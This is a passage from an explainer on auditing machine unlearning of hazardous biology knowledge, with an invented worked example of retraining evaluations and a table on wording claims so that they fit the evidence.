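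*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. For hazardous knowledge, an evaluator should ask for both test results and the developer's records. The tests show what the model can do, and the records can confirm that the tested weights are the ones the developer plans to release.

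### From an invented result to a final statement

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model after unlearning hazardous biology. The plan assumes an attacker who has public biology text and enough compute for 2,000 training steps. The model passes only if the evaluator is confident that it keeps less than 10% of the original model's advantage over a model that never had the knowledge.

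The evaluator retrains all three models at five learning rates with five seeds each. For each model, 200 questions serve to pick the best run, and another 600 to score it once. These are the invented results on the 600 questions, with a separate set of safe questions in the last row:

| | Original model | Unlearned model | Model without the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, before retraining | 66% | 27% | 34% |
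| Letters, after retraining | 68% | 41% | 37% |
| Written answers, before retraining | 48% | 5% | 9% |
| Written answers, after retraining | 50% | 17% | 12% |
| Safe related questions, before retraining | 88% | 81% | 86% |

Before retraining, the unlearned model has a letter score close to chance and shows little damage to safe knowledge. These results don't justify a developer's claim that the hazardous knowledge has been removed, because the letter score could be this low even if the knowledge were only suppressed.

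After retraining, the letter score rises by 14 points. Seven of those points only bring the model up to the starting score of the model without the knowledge, and that model gained three points from the same training. The remaining four points are within the margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a critic who wrote that retraining brought the hazardous knowledge back would also be overstating the result.

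The written answers are more informative. After retraining, the unlearned model is five points ahead of the model without the knowledge, with a margin of error of about four points. The share of the original model's advantage that remains is

(17 − 12) / (50 − 12) ≈ 13%

with a range of roughly 3% to 24%. The model therefore doesn't pass, though the unlearning clearly made a large difference. A statement that fits the evidence would be:

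> We retrained this version of the model on public biology text for up to 2,000 steps. On 600 questions that we kept out of the retraining, it then wrote the correct answer 17% of the time, compared with 50% for the original model and 12% for a model that never had the knowledge. Some of the hazardous knowledge probably remains, and we can't rule out that it is more than the 10% our plan allowed. We did not test larger retraining budgets or whether the model could help someone carry out a harmful task.

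Other kinds of evidence call for similar care with wording:

| Evidence | Too strong | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The letter score is near chance | The model no longer knows the material | The model rarely picks the right letter when we ask plain questions |
| Eight prompt attacks fail | Nobody can get the knowledge out with a prompt | The model resisted these eight attacks at the budget we tested |
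| Held-out facts don't return after retraining | The knowledge is absent from the weights | Retraining within this budget recovered no more than it did in a model without the knowledge |
| Held-out facts return, well above the control | The unlearning had no effect | At least some of the knowledge was still in the weights |
| An audit confirms that the developer filtered the training data | The model can't help with the dangerous task | The developer removed the documents that the filter caught |
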